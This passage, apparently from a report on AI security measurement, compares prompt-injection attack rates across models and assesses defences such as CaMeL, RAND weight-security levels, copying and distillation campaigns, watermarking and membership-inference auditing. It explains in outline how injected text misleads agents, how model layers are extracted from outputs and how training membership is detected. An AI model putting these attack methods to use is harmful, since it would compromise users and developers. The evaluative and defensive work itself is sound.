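With auto mode, a model that had failed in most scenarios failed in only one of 1,290 attempts. For the models with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar scenarios that ten such attempts would break is about 2.3%, if the 129 scenarios are independent. Anthropic also does not state whether the testers could adjust their attacks to auto mode, so it is unclear whether the last two columns come from an adaptive test or a fixed one.

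The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* takes the zero as a sign that prompt injection may be solved for browser agents, and notes that OpenAI conceded in December that it might never be fully solved. Anthropic defends auto mode by arguing that an attack has to get past two independent layers. But, as with two backdoor detectors, the layers may make the same mistake. Both may classify an attack as harmless if it asks for something ordinary, such as marking one email as read.

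Probes alone reduced attack success less than auto mode did, and they did not always reduce the number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded. In coding, they lowered the attack success rate per attempt against Mythos 5 only from 0.45% to 0.41%, and the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11 of 40. The increase may be due to chance, but the results suggest that probes did little to stop an attacker who kept trying.

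Attack success rates from different tests are hard to compare. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that browser attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time without safeguards and 1.4% with its newest safeguards. The later Opus 4.8 had a rate of 31.5% without safeguards. The Opus 4.5 test used an automated attacker with 100 attempts per environment and counted only the attacks that the model happened to come across. The Opus 4.8 test used professionals, ten attempts, and scenarios chosen so that the model always saw the attack, so the rates without safeguards can't be used to tell whether the newer model was weaker.

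Results do not carry over between settings. Anthropic announced that Mythos 5 had the best score yet on Gray Swan's external benchmark, where it did better than Sonnet 5. In the browser test, however, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded about 30 times as often as attacks on Sonnet 5. Extended thinking had no consistent effect. With it, the attack success rate for Opus 4.8 fell from 17.4% to 7.0% in coding but rose from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser.

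### Comparing developers

A buyer choosing between companies needs a test in which all the models face the same attacks. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 includes one, based on 1,130 attacks from another Gray Swan competition with 28 new scenarios. This test replaced the benchmark made from the 2025 competition, which no longer distinguished between Claude models because their scores were nearly perfect.

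| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts on Opus 5. Anthropic ran its own models without safeguards and the others through their public interfaces, which may have included safeguards, so that difference cannot explain Claude's lead. The choice of attacks might explain part of it. The test uses a fixed set of attacks, and a model does worse on attacks that people developed against it, so Anthropic treats its figure for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as not comparable. Gray Swan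 also gives participating developers the successful attacks on their own models, and they can train against similar ones.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (August 2025) included prompt-injection results on the benchmark from the first competition, where attackers given ten attempts succeeded on 56.8% of the tested behaviours. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes adaptive attacks that tried to make a Gemini agent send out a user's private information. It reports that a more capable model was not automatically safer. Gemini did improve later. In the replays by Dziemian and colleagues, 45% of the attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro.

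Anthropic's cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 5 are unusually informative because they break down injection results by setting, number of attempts and whether safeguards were used. VentureBeat wrote that the same breakdown for Opus 4.6 lets security teams treat injection as a measurable risk. The Opus 5 injection results don't include how many ordinary tasks the probes and auto mode interrupt, so a buyer can't tell whether these safeguards are precise or block a lot of ordinary work too.

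Short summaries omit most of this detail. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released on September 22, reports that the model performed similarly to Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card. The card's summary also warns that the model is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic's launch page, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), describes the model as "more resistant than Opus 5 to prompt injection". This description gives no rate, attack budget or setting, and it claims an improvement where the card reports similar or better performance.

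### CaMeL and limits built into the system

All the rates so far measure how often planted text misleads a model. Another approach assumes that this will sometimes happen and limits what the model can then do. The simplest version is to withhold a tool. An assistant that can read email but not send it cannot forward anything, even when planted text misleads it. Anthropic considers the combination of private data and the power to act especially dangerous. Removing either one removes much of the risk, but also much of the assistant's usefulness.

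*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proposes CaMeL, a less drastic design that separates the model that plans from the model that reads. Suppose a user writes, "Send Bob the document he asked for in our last meeting", and the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name.

1. A planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program: find the notes, extract the address and the document's name, fetch the document, send it.
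2. A reading model, which has no tools, goes through the notes and returns the two values that the program needs.
3. An interpreter, an ordinary piece of software, runs the program. It labels every value with its source and with the people allowed to see it, and any value computed from others inherits their restrictions.
4. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. The policy might allow a document to go only to people who already have access to it. If the check fails, the system stops or asks the user.

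An attacker who plants "forward all mail to this address" in the notes achieves nothing, because the planning model never reads the notes and the program has no step that forwards mail. An attacker could instead change Bob's address in the notes. Separating the two models does not prevent this, because the program sends the document to whatever address the notes contain. The labels block the transfer because the new address belongs to someone without access to the document.

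The agent therefore takes only actions that the program provides for and the policy allows, whatever the outside content contains. This guarantee holds however persuasive the attack is, even if neither model recognises it.

The guarantee holds only if the user's request is trustworthy, the interpreter and tools work correctly, and the labels reflect who really controls each source. A user who pastes in a stranger's text can poison the request that the planning model receives. Someone must also write policies that fit the user's wishes. A policy that is too loose permits harm, and one that is too strict asks for approval so often that users click "yes" without reading.

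Even when all of this holds, CaMeL does not block false information, because it controls actions but does not check whether text is true. A planted review, for example, can distort a summary of a product's reviews. Some information can also leak indirectly. A program that loads a web page once for every unread message reveals the number of unread messages to whoever runs the website.

On AgentDojo, the system completed 77% of tasks with its guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. This drop in completed tasks looks small compared with the drop caused by the filter PIGuard, which nearly halved the number of tasks Gemini completed in tests by Nasr and colleagues, although the models and set-ups differ.

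The loss is greatest for the kind of request that made the goal hard to define. When a user says "do whatever my accountant is asking for", any planner must read the accountant's email to write the program, and reading it removes the guarantee. The designer can refuse such tasks, send them to the user for approval, or accept the risk for a few trusted senders.

Agents that operate a screen have this problem at every step, since the next click depends on what the screen shows. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster and colleagues (2026) have the planner write out a tree of possible steps before it sees the screen. Planted text then cannot add a step, but an attacker can still alter buttons or messages on the page to steer the agent down the wrong branch. Preventing that takes further measures. Their system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on a standard test of computer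 use.

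## Confidentiality of the model itself

A developer can lose control of a secret model in two ways. A thief can steal the model's weights, or a customer can query the model many times and train another model on its answers. The thief has the model itself and can run it without the developer's filters or monitoring. Querying produces only an imitation, but it requires no break-in because the developer sells access.

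### RAND's five security levels

RAND, a US research organisation, set out the usual scale for protection against weight theft in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). For each level, from SL1 to SL5, RAND names the attackers that a system should stop and lists what experts consider the minimum measures for stopping them. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Tests added at this level |
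|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Internal reviews |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | External reviews, rewards for reporting flaws |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Attacks by an elite outside team that sees the design and code |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level groups | Manual and automated attempts to extract the weights |
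| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Active search for unknown software flaws |

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 kinds of attack, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and armed break-ins, and the experts rated how feasible each was for five classes of attacker on a scale from 1 to 5. RAND then assigned most countermeasures to the lowest security level at which the attack they counter scored above 1. Eight kinds of attack scored 1 for the three weakest classes of attacker but higher for at least one of the two strongest, so a company needs defences against them only from SL4 upwards.

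A security level (SL) therefore rates safeguards against a class of attacker and is not a measured success rate. The scores summarise expert opinion about a single operation against an average technology company with SL1 protection, where any step that brings the attacker closer to the weights counts as a success. The scale does not estimate how often attackers would steal the weights from a company at SL3.

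The definitions are also imprecise. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. If "likely" means that each operation has a 90% chance of failing, the chance that ten independent operations all fail is only 35% (0.9¹⁰), so a company could meet the definition and still probably lose its weights to a group that kept trying.

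RAND's benchmarks call for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker has a 30% chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all of them is 9% with two layers, 0.8% with four and 0.007% with eight. But these figures don't apply if a forgotten copy of the weights sits on a less protected server, because an attacker who finds it may face none of those layers.

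The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but not on the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND considered SL5 unattainable in 2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), developed with AI companies and government partners, begins to set detailed requirements for SL5. Its first revision covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware, so a company that met it would not yet be at SL5. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that private firms cannot reach SL5 without government help, partly because they would bear the cost while everyone would share the national security benefit.

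### Tests of weight security

Attempted break-ins are the most direct evidence for a security level, but a company can arrange only a few serious ones. If five independent attempts by elite teams all fail, the 95% upper bound on their success rate is still 45%. Getting the bound below 5% would take 59 attempts, all of them failures. Even then, the bound would apply only to attackers like the hired teams, and a state may know of undisclosed software flaws or have recruits inside the company.

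A company can measure parts of its defence more precisely, such as the minimum time an attacker would need to copy the weights out of its network. Copying two terabytes of weights over an unrestricted connection of one gigabit per second, for example, takes about four and a half hours. If hardware limits outgoing data to one megabyte per second, copying them takes about 23 days, which gives the company much more time to notice the theft.

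If customers' answers leave by the same route, the limit must be high enough to let them through. A model that produces 10 billion tokens a day, at about four bytes each, needs a limit of at least 40 gigabytes a day. An attacker who could secretly use a tenth of that would need 500 days to extract the weights. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal service, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

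A company can also stage thefts of dummy files and record how many its monitoring catches and how quickly. The absence of known thefts is much weaker evidence of good security. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

Estimates of an attack's cost can also be misleading. RAND gives the example of a browser flaw that costs $500,000 to buy or develop. A state that already has such a flaw can use it again for much less, so the $500,000 figure overstates the cost of its next attack.

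### Developers' claims and outside reviews

Anthropic claims in its *Risk Report* (February 2026) to protect the weights of its more capable models against most non-state attackers. The claim excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic defines these as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. SL3 is meant to stop insiders, including disgruntled employees, so the claim falls short of SL3 for the people best placed to steal the weights.

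Anthropic lists ten controls. For example, it limits outgoing data, requires a second employee to approve access to the weights, and blocks unapproved software on staff devices. An outsider can compare the list with RAND's benchmarks, but it does not include results from attempts to defeat the controls, so outsiders cannot use it to judge how well they work.

Outside assessments of developers' security are mostly informed guesses. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that perhaps a few were starting on SL4. The speaker added that none of this was publicly stated. RAND has since extended its SL scale to research insights, which can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. It considers it possible that most leading developers already take the measures for the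 lower levels.

Anthropic published a second risk report in August 2026. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an external review of the report but had not.

The August report also describes unauthorized use of Anthropic's models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected testers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any weights. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) describes what may be the same incident, in which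 members of a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced its limited release.

A count of security incidents is a poor measure of weight security if it treats a stolen access key the same as stolen weights, because a company can cancel the key but cannot recall the weights.

### The October 2026 intrusion

In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. According to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026), the agents exploited flaws in outside business software that Anthropic used, and reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and internal messages. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the outside software.

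Anthropic said that the intruders had reached only a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems. It said that model weights, source code and users' conversations remained safe, as reported in Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026). It also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

The intrusion is direct evidence of a weakness in outside software, which many companies share. Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, suppliers should be about as secure as the organisation, and in this case at least one apparently was not. The stolen information could also help with a later attack, for example by revealing whom to impersonate.

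Such an intrusion is much weaker evidence about how well a company protects its weights. If 80% of companies with poorly protected weights and 60% of those with well-protected weights would suffer one, then learning of an intrusion should raise a 50% estimate that a company's weights are poorly protected to only about 57%.

The agents' failure to reach the weights is informative only if they tried. Neither Cathedral's reported findings nor Anthropic's reply describes an attempt to move from the business systems to the weights. The days of failed direct attempts are somewhat better evidence for Anthropic's defences, but only Anthropic has described them. A useful test would give a team the same foothold, ask it to reach a dummy weight file, and record how far it got and which steps the monitoring detected.

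### Accuracy and fidelity of a copy

Copying by queries is easier to measure because a tester can compare the copy with the original. Let f be the original model, g the copy, and y the correct answer to an input x. Over a set of test inputs,

task accuracy = share of inputs for which g(x) = y,

fidelity = share of inputs for which g(x) = f(x).

Suppose the original classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly, and so do two copies.

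| | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|
| Both original and copy right | 820 | 895 |
| Only the original right | 80 | 5 |
| Only the copy right | 80 | 5 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 5 | 90 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 15 | 5 |
| Task accuracy of the copy | 90% | 90% |
| Fidelity | 82.5% | 98.5% |

Copy A matches the original's accuracy but labels 175 images differently from it, compared with 15 for copy B. A competitor who wants to sell a good classifier could use either copy equally well. An attacker who wants to develop adversarial examples on a copy and use them against the original would probably prefer B, because it shares most of the original's mistakes.

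A copy's fidelity should be compared with the agreement expected without copying. If someone trained a 90% accurate classifier without querying the original, and the two models' errors were independent, both would be right on about 81% of images. Copy A's fidelity of 82.5% is therefore almost no evidence of copying. Copy B's 98.5% is strong evidence, unless B and the original were trained on the same data.

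Exact agreement is a poor measure of copying for language models, since two answers can mean the same thing in different words. A tester can instead measure how much the copying narrowed the gap in ability between the two models. If a model scores 60 on a benchmark before training on the original model's answers and 70 afterwards, and the original scores 75, the copying closed two-thirds of the gap. The tester should also report the number of queries and their cost, since a copy that took 1,000 queries is a more serious failure of confidentiality than an equally good one that took 10 million.

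### Exact recovery from a model's outputs

Early attacks recovered some models almost exactly. In 2016 Florian Tramèr and colleagues attacked commercial prediction services that returned a probability with each answer. For a logistic regression, a simple classifier with one weight per input feature, the probability p satisfies

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w · x + b,

where w is the list of weights and b a constant. The attacker chooses x and receives p, so each query gives one linear equation. With d features there are d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 suitable queries are enough to solve for all of them. A model with 64 features falls to 65 queries.

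Tramèr and colleagues suggested that services round the probabilities they return or omit them. This makes the attack harder, but they showed that an attacker could still copy models from the predicted labels alone by making many more queries.

Large language models have too many layers for this method, but in 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of some commercial ones. That layer multiplies an internal list of d numbers by a matrix W to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary, so the lists of scores can vary in only d independent directions, however many tokens there are. An attacker who collects more than d complete lists can count those directions to find d, and can also work out W up to an unknown change of coordinates.

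For less than $20, the attack recovered this layer from two older OpenAI models and showed that their values of d were 1,024 and 2,048. Carlini and colleagues estimated that recovering the same layer from GPT-3.5 Turbo, then widely used, would cost less than $2,000. The attack relied on features that let customers see token probabilities and adjust the scores. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response, which blocked the cheapest versions of the attack. The attack did not recover the other layers, so it did not produce a working copy of any model.

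### The copying campaigns of 2026

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, can transfer useful abilities without recovering any weights. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Developer | Exchanges | Abilities targeted | Evidence for attribution |
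|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers | Request metadata traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool and computer use, vision | Metadata matching senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, timing of product plans |

The accounts got access through resellers, because Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of other customers. Individual prompts could look harmless, but the signs of copying were repetition on a huge scale, a narrow focus on valuable abilities, and, in DeepSeek's case, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. In some cases, other companies also corroborated Anthropic's findings.

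This is substantial evidence that the campaigns took place, though Anthropic also uses them to argue for export controls. The evidence for their effect is much weaker. The number of exchanges measures the attackers' effort rather than the quality of the copies. Anthropic argues that the accused developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but it does not compare models trained with and without Claude's answers.

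The campaigns were probably cheap by industry standards. If the average answer had 2,000 tokens and cost $15 per million tokens, 16 million answers would cost about $480,000, excluding resellers' charges and the cost of training. By comparison, RAND cites an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4.

### When distillation counts as theft

Anthropic accepts that distillation is legitimate in itself, and developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. It objects that the accused companies used false accounts and broke its terms of service and regional restrictions. It also warns that the copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

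One argument against calling this theft is that the developer sold the answers and still has its model. Developers also trained their own models on vast amounts of text without the authors' consent, which makes it awkward for them to claim control over what others learn from their models' text. These arguments have some force against a general ban on training on purchased answers, but they don't excuse using false identities, which would be deceptive even if the customer trained nothing.

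Whether someone improperly took a model's answers to train a copy depends on how they obtained the answers and what they had agreed to. Measurements of the copy cannot settle this, because a licensed copy and an unlicensed one can have the same accuracy and fidelity. A developer may also train on another model's answers unknowingly, because people have posted them on the web.

### Rate limits, detection and watermarks

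RAND's SL3 benchmark limits how many queries one set of credentials can make. This does little against someone with many accounts. The copying campaigns averaged about 700 exchanges per account, so a lifetime limit of 1,000 would not have stopped the average account, while an honest programmer who sent 50 requests a day would reach it in 20 days. A limit of 100 would have forced the copiers to open about 160,000 accounts, but would also have made the product useless to most paying customers. Rate limits work better when accounts are hard to fake, which may be why Anthropic has also tightened identity checks for educational and research accounts.

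Anthropic has built classifiers to detect copying in its traffic, but it has not published their error rates. As with backdoor detectors, even a good classifier raises mostly false alarms when its targets are rare. If 24,000 of a company's 5 million accounts are fraudulent, and a classifier flags 90% of those and 1% of the others, only about 30% of the flagged accounts are fraudulent. Evidence that links accounts, such as a shared payment method, can reduce the false alarms.

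The detection rate is harder to estimate, because a company doesn't know about the campaigns it missed. It could hire a team to run a copying campaign and count how many exchanges the team completed before losing access. The team would have to adapt, as real copiers do. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic detected that campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but does not state how many of the 13 million exchanges took place before detection.

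Watermarking aims to prove copying afterwards. In a common design, a secret key marks half the vocabulary as favoured at each step, and the model chooses favoured tokens slightly more often. If a text of T tokens contains G favoured ones, the test statistic is

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4).

Text without a watermark reaches z = 4 only about 3 times in 100,000. A model trained on watermarked answers may also choose the favoured tokens slightly more often than chance, and a tester can detect this by collecting enough text. If the copy chooses favoured tokens 51% of the time, 200 tokens give an average z of only 0.3, but 100,000 tokens give 6.3. With 100,000 tokens and a threshold of 4, the test misses about 1% of such copies, but about 80% if the rate is only 50.5%. These error rates assume independent token choices, which real text only approximates.

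In 2024 Tom Sander and colleagues detected training on watermarked text with a false-alarm probability below 1 in 100,000, even when only 5% of the training text had the watermark. A copier can weaken the trace by having another model rewrite the answers. Code, the main target of MiniMax's campaign, is also harder to watermark because it leaves less freedom in the choice of tokens. And when a copier uses the original only to grade another model's answers, as Anthropic says DeepSeek did, a bare score is too short to carry a watermark.

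### Whether a model on sale can be confidential

A company that sells a model's answers can, at least in principle, keep the weights secret, but not the model's behaviour, because every answer reveals some of it. A developer can at best make copying expensive, so the natural measure of confidentiality is how much money a copier saves by querying the model.

Suppose a rival could build a classifier of a given accuracy for $10 million on its own, or for $2 million by training on the answers of another company's model. Copying would save it $8 million. If identity checks and detection raised the cost of copying to $5 million, the saving would fall to $5 million. If they raised it to $10 million, copying would still be possible, but the rival would have no financial reason to do it.

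Like tested robust accuracy, this measure can overstate security, because the cheapest copying method that testers have found gives only an upper limit on the true cost of copying. A better method could suddenly lower that limit. The cost of building a model independently also keeps changing, and for leading language models only the developers can estimate it well. The measure is most practical for a narrow ability, such as one kind of coding task, where a tester can train small models with and without the original model's answers and compare what each result cost.

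## Confidentiality of training data

A company that sells a model's answers cannot keep the model's behaviour secret, but it can mathematically limit what anyone learns about a single training record. Researchers can measure this kind of confidentiality better than any other security goal for models, because a proof gives an upper bound on the leak and an attack gives a lower bound on the same scale. Robustness certificates also allow such a comparison, but each covers only small changes to one input, whereas a privacy proof covers every training record and every possible attack on the finished model.

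### Membership inference as a game

The least an attacker can learn about a record is whether it was in the training data. Learning this is called membership inference, and it can do harm on its own, for example if the data came from an HIV clinic. A defence that stops membership inference also stops stronger attacks, because an attacker who cannot tell whether a record was in the data cannot reconstruct it either.

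Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, define the attack as a game:

1. A challenger draws a training set from some population and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger flips a coin and picks either a record from the training set or a fresh record from the same population.
3. The attacker sees the record, queries the model and guesses whether the record is a member of the training set.

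The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attacker calls members. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that the attacker calls members.

Many studies reported only an attack's accuracy, the share of its guesses that are correct, which can hide a serious leak. Suppose an attacker tries to tell which of 2,000 patients had files in the training data, and 1,000 of them did. Attack A identifies 40 of these 1,000 with certainty and flips a coin for the other 1,960 patients. It guesses correctly for about 40 + 980 = 1,020 of the 2,000, or 51%. Attack B, which has a 51% chance of being right about each patient, has the same accuracy but reveals almost nothing about anyone.

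Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attacker can wrongly label only one of the 1,000 non-members as a member. Attack A still finds at least 40 members, while B finds about one, which is no better than random guessing.

The difference also matters for real attacks. One simple attack labels an image a member of the training set if the model's loss on it is low, since training reduces the loss on the training images. Against a CIFAR-10 classifier, it was right 60% of the time, but it was good only at recognising non-members. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% it found no members, and only 48% of the images it most confidently labelled as members were members.

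Using one loss threshold for every record fails because some images are easy for all models. A loss of 0.1 on a picture of a ship is no evidence that the target model trained on it if models that never did also have a loss of 0.1. But a loss of 0.3 on an odd picture is strong evidence if such models have a loss of about 3. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) of Carlini and colleagues makes this comparison for each record. It trains many models with and without that record, then calculates which group the target model's loss fits better. At low false-positive rates, LiRA identified ten times as many training records as earlier attacks.

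### The limit set by differential privacy

Differential privacy is a property of the training process, which has to involve randomness. Let M(D) be the model that process M produces from dataset D. The process is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

In words, adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance δ.

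The limit on membership inference follows directly. Suppose D contains Anna's record and D′ is the same dataset without it. Let S be the set of models for which a given attacker would answer "Anna is a member". The probability on the left is then the attacker's true-positive rate, and the one on the right is the false-positive rate, so

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

The derivation assumes nothing about the attacker's method or computing power. The attacker may even know every other record in the dataset.

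The same definition limits extraction. If Anna's record contains a random nine-digit number and the model never trained on her record, an attacker has a one-in-a-billion chance of guessing the number in one try. Ignoring δ, as the table does, training on her record can multiply that chance by at most e^ε.

| ε | Highest possible TPR at an FPR of 0.1% | Highest chance of guessing the number |
|---|---|---|
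| 0.1 | 0.11% | 1.1 in a billion |
| 1 | 0.27% | 2.7 in a billion |
| 2 | 0.74% | 7.4 in a billion |
| 4 | 5.5% | 55 in a billion |
| 8 | 99.97% | 3 in a million |

At ε = 8, the formula for the true-positive rate gives 298%, which sets no limit because a rate cannot exceed 100%. The 99.97% limit comes from applying the definition to the answer "Anna is not a member". A guarantee with ε = 8 therefore allows almost perfect membership inference, but it still makes an attacker very unlikely to extract a random number that appears in only one record. Whether a given ε is small enough depends on which of these leaks the owner wants to prevent.

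The usual way to train a network with this guarantee is DP-SGD, a modified form of ordinary training. At each step, the program computes a separate gradient for each example, shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed length to that length, and adds random noise to the sum. The shrinking limits how far any one example can move the weights, and the noise helps hide that movement. Each step still reveals a little about the training data, and a separate calculation adds up these amounts to give ε for the whole run. The noise also makes it harder for the model to learn what the developer wants it to learn.

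### Auditing a claimed epsilon

An auditor uses the same inequality in reverse. An attack with known error rates proves that

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) audited a program that classified handwritten digits with 98.9% accuracy and had a claimed privacy parameter ε of 0.21. They trained 100,000 models on the standard set of 60,000 digits, and another 100,000 on the same set plus one mislabelled image. They then used each model's loss on that image to guess whether it had been in the training set. They correctly identified 4,922 of the models trained with the image and wrongly flagged 174 of those trained without it.

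An ε of 0.21 allows the true-positive rate to be about 1.2 times the false-positive rate, and here it was 28 times as high. With a very cautious allowance for chance, which lowers the first rate to 4.491% and raises the second to 0.274%, the true ε was still at least

ln((0.04491 − 0.00001) / 0.00274) ≈ 2.8.

The cause was a programming error that made the noise too small by a factor of 4,096, the number of examples processed at each step.

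Such errors are common. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) found 13 privacy violations in 12 open-source libraries. Their tool runs a program with the same randomness on two datasets that differ in one record, then checks whether the values that should not depend on that record stay the same. This can locate the faulty step, whereas an attack on the finished model reveals only that something is wrong.

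An audited ε above the proven one means that the proof or the program contains an error. Usually the audited value is lower, which is harder to interpret because the proof may be too pessimistic, the attack too weak, or both. In one experiment in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023), programs that added too little noise had a claimed ε of 1.27. One auditing method detected the violation when the true value was 1.57, while another missed it even at 2.17. An owner with a proven ε of 2 and an audited ε of 0.5 can therefore promise customers only an ε of 2.

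The number of trials also limits what an audit can find. Suppose an attack makes no mistakes on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. At 95% confidence, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.3%, so the audit can show only that ε is at least about 5.8, even if the model leaks everything.

Nobody can train 200,000 large language models for an audit, so auditors write fictitious records, called canaries, and add a random half of them to the training data of one model. The earlier test of the email assistant, with 2,000 fictitious emails, was an audit of this kind. Suppose the attacker guesses that 20 of the 1,000 included emails and 10 of the 1,000 excluded emails were in the training data. The true-positive rate of 2% and false-positive rate of 1% suggest an ε of at least ln 2, or about 0.7. But the counts are so small that the 95% confidence intervals include a true-positive rate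 as low as 1.2% and a false-positive rate as high as 1.8%, so the audit would not prove that the model leaks at all.

The choice of canaries also matters. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) warns that a poor choice of test data or guessing method makes the lower bound loose. A canary made of random words may be too strange for a lightly fine-tuned model to learn, while a very ordinary one has little detectable effect on the model. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) generate canaries using a language model with unusually random word choice, which produces odd but readable emails. They also tested keeping a fine-tuned model private and publishing only text it generated. An attacker could still identify many canaries by training a second model on the published text.

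### Membership tests on language models

Some of the most impressive results for membership inference on language models did not measure membership. A popular benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) reports that other researchers trained a simple word-counting program to tell the two groups apart. The program learned to recognise how old an article was and, without access to the language model, found 94.7% of the members at a false-positive rate of 5%, better than any published attack.

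Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by using models whose developers published the training data, its order and copies of the model saved during training. The developers had shuffled the data, so the texts used just before and just after a copy was saved are alike, except that the copy has trained only on the earlier ones. On Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, six attacks correctly identified between 0.6% and 2.5% of the earlier texts as training data at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 1% for random guessing.

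These attacks took little compute. LiRA is much stronger but requires many extra models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 of them to attack models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the attack scores a random member above a random non-member, stayed below 0.7 when the target models trained once on the usual amount of text for their size. One model trained once on a smaller dataset reached 0.75. Repeated passes through the data increased the leak, with one model's AUC rising from 0.57 after one pass to 0.80 after ten.

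*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 membership-inference attacks on models with up to 32 billion parameters. The test texts came from inside and outside the training data and were matched for vocabulary and, where possible, date and quality. The best attacks had an average AUC of 0.68. One of them compares how well the model predicts a text with how much an ordinary compression program can shrink it.

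The results behind that average varied widely with the type of data. On scientific papers, even the stronger attacks did no better than chance, but on a set of school mathematics problems, the compression attack reached an AUC of 0.99 against the largest model. An owner who relied on the average of 0.68 would badly underestimate the leak from data like these problems. AUC also has the same weakness as accuracy, because it counts performance at false-positive rates far too high for a useful attack.

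Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) report much greater success in *Pop Quiz Attack*. They turn a text into multiple-choice questions and report an average AUC of 0.873 on six models, including GPT-4o. A high AUC is strong evidence of a leak only if the members and non-members are otherwise alike. When Shi and colleagues removed the matching between these groups from their own benchmark, one attack's AUC on mathematical web pages rose by 0.42 and another's fell by 0.31.

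### Rates of verbatim extraction

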